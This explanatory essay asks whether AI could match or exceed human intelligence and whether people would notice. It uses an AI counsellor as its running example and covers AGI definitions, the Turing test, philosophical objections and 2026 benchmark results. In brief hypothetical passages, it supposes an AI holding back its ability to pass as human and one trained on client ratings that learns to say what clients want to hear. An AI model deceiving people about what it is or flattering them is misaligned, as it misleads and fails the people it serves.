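# Could AI match or exceed human intelligence, and would people notice?

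## What would it mean for AI to match people, and for people to notice?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do mental work, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or reading an X-ray. For most of the field's history, each machine did one such task, but today a single system does many. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that within about a decade, building a system that equals a human mind has gone from speculation to a goal that many of the largest AI organisations are working towards. This goal comes with the claim that AI will match and then exceed people at every kind of mental task, and that this could happen without people noticing.

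The usual example is a counsellor, meaning anyone who gives psychological help by talking, from a therapist to a volunteer on a crisis line. Today, the AI in that example would be a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and to do that well it has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

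People who use the counsellor example tend to treat four claims as one: that an AI will do the counsellor's work as well as a person, that it will then do it better, that clients will be unable to tell it from a person, and that it will therefore replace human counsellors. Most of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

Suppose an AI counsellor remembers every word of forty sessions, replies within a second at four in the morning and never confuses a client's sister with her aunt. Its clients might recover faster than anyone else's, but they would soon realise it wasn't a person. A chatbot with a warm, slightly untidy style that agrees with whatever the client says could pass for a human counsellor for half an hour without reducing the client's fear of going outdoors. An AI might also match good counsellors but never surpass them, if recovery depends mostly on the client's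 life outside the sessions.

Whether AI replaces people also depends on factors such as cost and law. A health service with a six-month waiting list could offer a chatbot, label it as one and employ fewer counsellors next year. Clients would know they were talking to a chatbot, and it would only need to be cheap and tolerable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a system may also be technically able to do valuable work and still go unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. A licensing law, for example, would be enough to keep a capable chatbot out of counselling.

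### Which tasks, and which people?

Counselling is one job, but the larger claim is about human-level AI, which would do as well as people at essentially all mental tasks. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists. Legg originally described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people count, and the best-known definitions differ mainly on those two points.

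The Charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes systems "generally smarter than humans", without tying the comparison to economic value. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes an earlier work-based standard, the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research: a machine of human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. Such tests have an obvious measure, but some abilities have no clear price. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, which makes this an awkward gap for a question about counsellors.

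Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a far higher bar. In Kantrowitz's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis said a system must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, stressing "all". It would have to produce a theory as new as general relativity, found a new genre of art as Picasso did, and control a body as athletes do. Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a system superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein developed general relativity with a human brain. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity by itself (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

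Legg sets a much lower bar. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do every sort of mental task one would normally expect a person to do. He argues that many people would fail a higher standard. But to qualify, a system must first pass every one of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known. A team of people with full access to its inner workings then gets a month or two to find an ordinary mental task it cannot do. Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new physics and symphonies. That is close to what Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, calls simply AGI, so Legg's minimal AGI would fall short of Hassabis's definition.

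In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as their standard. Drawing on the tests psychologists use on people, they score an AI on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. They distinguish the human-level AI this measures from "economy-level AI", since no single educated adult has the specialised know-how of a whole workforce.

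*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to several of these definitions. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it is a poor measure of general intelligence, and that the speed with which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better one. This seems a fair point about the word "general", but it matters less here because the question is whether AI will match people, however narrow their intelligence may be.

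### Breadth, level and superintelligence

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate breadth from level of performance. Musser notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this distinction in "Levels of AGI", which grades narrow and general systems separately. Above "No AI", the levels are Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman in its narrow field. They rated ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as "Emerging AGI", and no general system had yet reached Competent.

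A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so it may still fail at some. The comparison group also matters. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare an AI counsellor with human counsellors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from the same laboratory, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and measures ten mental faculties, including social cognition. Most adults have no training in counselling, so an AI could easily do better than the typical adult but worse than the typical counsellor. Whether it had "matched people" would then depend on the sample.

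Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best people at nearly all mental tasks. "Nearly all" excludes narrow systems such as chess programs, as IEEE, the engineers' professional body, explains of a similar wording. Researchers agree less on how far AI must exceed people to qualify. Morris and colleagues require it to outperform every human. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Legg says he has tried several definitions and found a significant problem with each.

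A hypothetical AI system works only through a screen. It does better than the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, including learning new ones, and at most paid desk work. It has never produced a new scientific theory, and it miscounts the lines that meet at one point in a tangled diagram, though almost any adult could count them correctly.

| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? | Reason |
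|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes, if desk work makes up most valuable work | It outperforms people at that work |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | It is above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not quite | Visual reasoning counts, so the score falls short of 100 per cent |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | No | One ordinary failure is enough |
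| Hassabis's full human range | No | It has no new theory to its name, and no body |

The system is the same in every row. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran the same exercise on a real argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the conclusion. Three other families of definition did not, and an economic one gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but further data about the systems would not have removed the disagreement. Forecasts also depend on the definition. In the expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, respondents estimated when unaided machines will do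 every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The imagined system would not meet that standard, because it could not clear a blocked drain.

### The Turing test

All these definitions concern what a system can do. Whether clients could tell the system from a person is a separate question, and the best-known test for that comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss, with one that people could settle by experiment.

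In Turing's game, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, who are both out of sight, and must work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often as before. In the version researchers now use, the judge talks by text with one person and one machine and has to say which is human. Typing hides voice and body, which Turing considered irrelevant, and the questions can be about almost anything.

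Turing never specified how long the game should last or how many rounds it should run, and he was not very clear about what counts as passing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three readings. On the first, interrogators must be wrong as often when the machine plays as when a man and a woman play. On the second, the machine must do better than chance, so its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, must be above 50 per cent. The third requires a win rate of only 30 per cent. A machine that wins 40 per cent of its games would pass on the third reading but fail on the second.

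The 30 per cent comes from a forecast, which Turing did not offer as a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The contest programs described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggest that this date was too early. In 1952 Turing said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to succeed at the game without such limits, though in 2023 Morris and colleagues wrote that LLMs passed some versions of the test.

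In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing remarks that a man posing as a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine posing as a person likewise has to hide whatever it does conspicuously better than people. An AI that exceeds human counsellors may therefore need to work below its best to go undetected, so "better" and "unable to tell" conflict to some degree.

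Turing's interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine and spends the whole game trying to identify it. A client in distress has other concerns and may never ask whether the counsellor is a machine, but has more time to notice if they talk to the same counsellor every week for a year. "Indistinguishable" therefore means little until someone specifies the judge, the conditions and the time allowed. Given these, an AI is indistinguishable from a person if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart.

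### What people might fail to notice

The simplest kind of noticing is realising that a speaker is an AI, which is what the Turing test is about. An expert can also notice, or miss, that a system does a job better than people do. A senior counsellor might know which of a hundred transcripts came from an AI and still misjudge how good the replies are, especially when the better reply looks odd to someone who would not have thought of it. Finally, a society can notice, or miss, that human-level AI exists.

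Recognising that a particular system is an AI is different from recognising that human-level AI has arrived, and people can do either without the other. Strong chess players know that Stockfish is a program that beats them, and nobody takes this as a sign that AI has reached human level. A client whom a chatbot fools may have read a long article about AI counsellors the day before. A population could also talk to openly labelled AIs all day and miss the arrival of human-level AI because people don't agree on what would count as human-level.

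There is already some confusion about whether AI has matched people. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that when the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test. Legg called the announcement premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In the earlier Google DeepMind interview, he described people outside the field who ask whether AI already has human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do and is better at physics. He guesses that no verdict will ever settle the matter, and that some years from now AIs will be capable in so many ways that people will just call them AGI and the word will come to mean whatever those systems are.

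## Could machines match or exceed human intelligence in principle?

People who forecast when human-level AI will arrive assume that it can. Several philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued that it cannot. Some of their arguments would rule out any machine with a human mind, while others would only show that nobody will build one with current methods.

### The case from brains and evolution

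The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for possibility premise by premise, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. One version relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the processes inside a brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
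3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. As far as biologists can tell, every organ of the body is a machine in this sense. The second premise rests on the idea that computers can simulate small-scale physics as closely as anyone likes, and therefore can also simulate the larger systems that physics produces. The third is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. This sets aside John Searle's objection that a simulated brain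 might behave intelligently without understanding anything.

One could resist the argument by holding that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it influences behaviour in a way no machine could copy, though he does not regard the matter as settled. The second premise looks more vulnerable, because a brain may obey physical laws entirely and still be too intricate for anyone to measure and copy.

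Chalmers's other argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. They might use artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones go through to the next round, or machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to data.

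Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. It is hard to say how much, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rarely that happens. But even great luck would only show that intelligence is hard to find by blind search, and engineers have working examples to study. Anyone who thinks machines can never match people therefore has to name something brains do that no artificial system could.

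### Gödel's theorem

The most famous candidate comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. He showed how to construct one, now called the system's Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this statement is not provable in the system". A proof of the sentence would make it false, and a contradiction would follow. So if the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true.

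Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument against mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so whatever it can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and covers simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove.
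3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So a person can do something the machine cannot, and no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The natural reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, but that makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that this holds even for a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, because it must follow some finite rule, which a person can take into account. Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, and some other machine might have the answer. Lucas thought this was irrelevant, because a mechanist has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas could then find something that machine couldn't do.

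The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. To know that it is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. To refute the claim that he is himself a machine running on system S, Lucas would have to know that S is consistent, and so that his own mathematical reasoning contains no contradiction. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection to the argument is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

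Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he answered that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and drop them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Neither answer seems good enough. Our beliefs could contain a contradiction from which nobody has yet drawn any conclusions, and an assumption we cannot do without may still be false. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that mechanism could also survive because the mind might be a formal system too complicated for any person to work out its Gödel sentence.

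The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. Suppose some formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can work out. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so if she supposes that she is F, she can conclude that F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the statement that she is F. On the same supposition, F′ is also sound, so she can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But she is now reasoning within F′, which cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes that F cannot exist.

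Chalmers blames the contradiction on a different assumption, that she knows her own reasoning is sound. Without that assumption, F may exist after all. The history of mathematics gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody showed that it was wrong until 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague.

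*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the consistency statement that arithmetic cannot prove is stronger than consistency requires, and that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. On that view, machines lack the limitation that Lucas and Penrose rely on.

Even if the argument worked, an AI that could not assert one peculiar sentence of arithmetic might still do as well as people at essentially all mental tasks, including counselling. Lucas himself allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects and still have this weakness. Penrose goes further and holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers points out that these would still be physical processes, so people could in principle build a device that uses them.

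### Bodies, social life and meaning

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people think by relying on bodily skill and a feel for situations rather than by following explicit rules, and that they could never write most of this down. The AI programs of the day did follow explicit rules, and his criticism of them has held up well. But Chalmers observes that a system without such rules can still be mechanical, for example a network of simple connected units. LLMs are networks of roughly that kind, so Dreyfus's argument does not apply to them in the same way.

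In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied a related objection to more recent AI. She doubts that intelligence can be separated from the body, emotions and culture that shape it. The objection has some force for counselling, because a counsellor has been tired, ashamed and frightened, and has learned about other people by living among them.

Yet machines can have cameras, limbs and long-term interactions with people, so the objection applies mainly to AI that learns from text alone. It is also unclear how much first-hand experience a task requires. Men can be good midwives, and people blind from birth use colour words correctly. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that can think without ever having had senses. Such a being could presumably do mathematics, but it is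 much less obvious that it could help a widower through his grief.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the link between words and what speakers intend to convey about the world. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, each with one stranded English speaker. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take one speaker's place. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

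One reply is that the patterns convey more than this story suggests. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whom Chalmers cites, argue that a word's meaning lies largely in how it connects with other concepts. Chalmers holds that thoughts grounded in such connections can even be true or false of the world. Experiments give some support to the idea that text conveys the structure of things. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the way text-trained models arrange colour words partly matches how people perceive the colours.

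Developers now also train many models on images and sound, which Bender and Koller's argument does not cover. The octopus fails because the two castaways never discussed bears, but an LLM learns from a large part of what people have written, including plenty about bears. Bender and Koller may still be right that it understands none of this, but if so, its lack of understanding need not show in what it does.

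### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

A more technical objection grants that the mind is a kind of computation, and so that human-level AI is possible in principle. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building it by learning from data is still intractable, because the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that no realistic amount would be enough.

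They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect records of human behaviour as she likes. Each record pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, and the records come from a distribution *D*. For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show, out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has room for a program of length *K*. Her task, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* such that, with probability at least δ(*n*),

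Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* measures the complexity of the situations. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess looks human. If people might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours, it is 1 per cent, and the algorithm has to beat 1 per cent by the margin ε(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* as *n* grows. So Ingenia may fail most of the time, and when she succeeds, her AI need only be slightly better than a random one.

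The proof that even this is intractable works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers. The solver is promised that either some efficient program below a given size gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had earlier showed that this puzzle is intractable.

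Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the samples from the puzzle as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists. If it didn't, she would know that none exists. She could then solve the puzzle quickly, but the puzzle has no fast solution, so her method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them properly.

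Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in how van Rooij and colleagues use *D*. They introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution, in which people's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess.

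Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out much simpler tasks than human-like behaviour. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet researchers had trained networks to classify those images by 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is darker than a certain shade of grey is intractable.

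A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that learned ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images, and some other bias might suit human behaviour. The proof could instead rely on behaviour that people deliberately make unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret key, but Guerzhoy replies that failing to learn those would be of no interest. He claims only that nobody has shown human-like AI to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

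This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Even a repaired version would mainly be about resemblance to people, and an AI counsellor would not need to resemble people to do the job as well as they do.

### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a stronger conclusion, that AGI is impossible. They are materialists, so their argument does not depend on a soul. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can get an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a natural and social environment.

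Their main reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two can differ. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player with £100 who wins once and loses once has £90 left, and over many rounds almost every player's money shrinks towards zero.

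They argue that machine learning needs future data to come from the same distribution as the training data. In human life the distribution keeps changing, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later. That is true, but it doesn't show that good performance is impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, without any guarantee that what they learned will still apply.

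Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain responds well to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system can do this, which raises the question of why a copy could not. They give three answers. First, the principle that a computer can simulate any finite physical system is a conjecture. Second, simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings. Third, even an exact simulation would produce only one course of events, which would not help anyone forecast an open environment.

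The second answer is a good reason not to expect anyone to simulate a brain particle by particle. But Chalmers's argument requires only a system that behaves approximately as a brain does. A copy whose thoughts diverged from the original's within a second could be just as intelligent. The third answer doesn't seem to help either, because a person isn't a forecast of their environment and can still cope with it.

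That leaves systems that learn, such as LLMs. Landgrebe and Smith predict that these will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Experiments can test this prediction, and AI systems' new proofs of open mathematical problems already count against a broad version of it. It is harder to dismiss their narrower argument that much human skill is practical and works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it.

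### How machines could go beyond people

None of these objections shows that machines cannot match people. Chalmers argues that machines could also exceed people if they are built by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If engineers reach human level with a learning algorithm, for example, they can soon improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Brain emulation is different, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain, but Chalmers expects that emulations would help researchers find an extendible method. It would be a surprising coincidence if, as a sceptic might claim, evolution had stopped at about the highest intelligence possible.

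In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines could far exceed human intelligence. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the repeated improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

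The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings an equal or greater gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose intelligence has a numerical scale and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks proportionality plausible and notes that small differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design, but this is far from being evidence for the thesis. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

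Intelligence may also not be a single quantity. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities would then grow only if they depend on that one. This dependence is easier to believe of science than of counselling, so systems could become vastly better programmers while hardly improving as counsellors. Chalmers answers that better designers might at least be better at building good counsellors, if they chose to. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivation, since people or the machines themselves may decide not to build successors.

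Machines could also exceed people without being cleverer. An AI that thinks as well as an engineer but ten times as fast would do ten years of desk work in one. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time. Once AIs do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, though probably far above the speed of a brain. Experiments on people or crops would also take as long as they do now.

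Copying may matter just as much. A human counsellor takes decades to raise and train, and can see only one client at a time. Once developers have trained an AI counsellor, they can run as many copies as they have computers for. Ten thousand copies of an average counsellor could see ten thousand clients at once, though each client would still get average counselling.

### Can a system trained on human work do better than people?

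A common objection is that LLMs learn by predicting what people wrote, so at best they can write like people. A perfect imitator would also make the mistakes people make.

That would be true of a system that imitated one author. But an LLM learns from millions, and a group can know more than any of its members. Suppose 101 advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

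P = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

On average, about 40 of the 101 advisers will be wrong, give or take 5, so a majority will rarely be wrong at once. With only three such advisers, the majority would be right 65 per cent of the time, and with eleven, about 75 per cent. A system that copied one adviser at random would be right 60 per cent of the time. A system that learned all their habits and gave the most common answer would be right 98 per cent of the time, even though no adviser it learned from was right more than 60 per cent of the time.

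The weak point is the assumption that the advisers judge independently. If they all repeat the same newspaper, 101 of them are no better than one. Even partly shared errors limit how accurate the majority can be. Suppose each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time on four questions in five, but only 20 per cent of the time on the fifth, because of a popular myth. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the myths wrong, so it scores about 80 per cent, and adding more advisers would not raise its score above that. People's writing is full of shared errors of this sort, including errors about what helps unhappy people.

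To get past them, a system needs something other than human opinion to learn from. In mathematics and programming, developers can let a model attempt a problem many times, use software to check the answers, and train the model on the attempts that succeed. What the model learns then depends on what the software can check, and the model may find solutions that no person has written down.

Games provide the clearest case of machines exceeding human ability. In 2017 DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games to study. It played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and it learned from the results which moves tended to win. Within about a day of training, it could beat the leading programs in all three games, including chess programs that were already far better than any person.

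Counselling has no similarly clear measure of success. If developers trained an AI counsellor on its clients' ratings, it might learn to say whatever clients like to hear. The clients' recovery a year later would be a better measure, but developers would have to wait for it, and it depends on many things besides the counsellor. AI may therefore surpass people early in work that a computer can check, and much later, if at all, in work where even experts disagree about what went well.

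These arguments don't establish when human-level AI might arrive or how it might be built. The argument from evolution would be just as strong if human-level AI were three hundred years away, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the program by hand. The method could determine whether AI exceeds people soon after matching them, since a learning algorithm leaves obvious room for improvement, unlike a faithful copy of a brain.

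## How do today's AI systems compare with people across tasks?

In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but most of the freelance work they produce would not satisfy a paying client. Researchers track these strengths and weaknesses with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare AI with people only if people have done the same tasks, and some benchmarks have no human score.

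### Mathematics and software

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that this can also happen with no outside force. Their proof also has a version that a computer can check, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who deserves credit for the method behind the September proof.

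AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the model the company released that month. Astra only turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. But Astra has also helped to improve a result about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven bound was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Most professional mathematicians never improve a bound this famous.

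Software is another field where a computer can check much of the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, current models finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. The quality is less consistent. FrontierCode 1.1 measures whether maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes, and Astra scored 53.3 per cent on its main set of tasks.

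### Learning unfamiliar games

AI systems can learn mathematics and programming from a vast written record. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is instead meant to test how well a system learns something new. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores well if it completes the levels in few actions compared with this baseline.

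Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test and 99.9 per cent in another.

The two tests used different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using earlier work.

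OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

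Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it had to put everything it needed into its notes, under the same conditions as all other models, and 99.9 per cent with the kind of memory its developer designed for it. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the second test seems the fairer comparison with them. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

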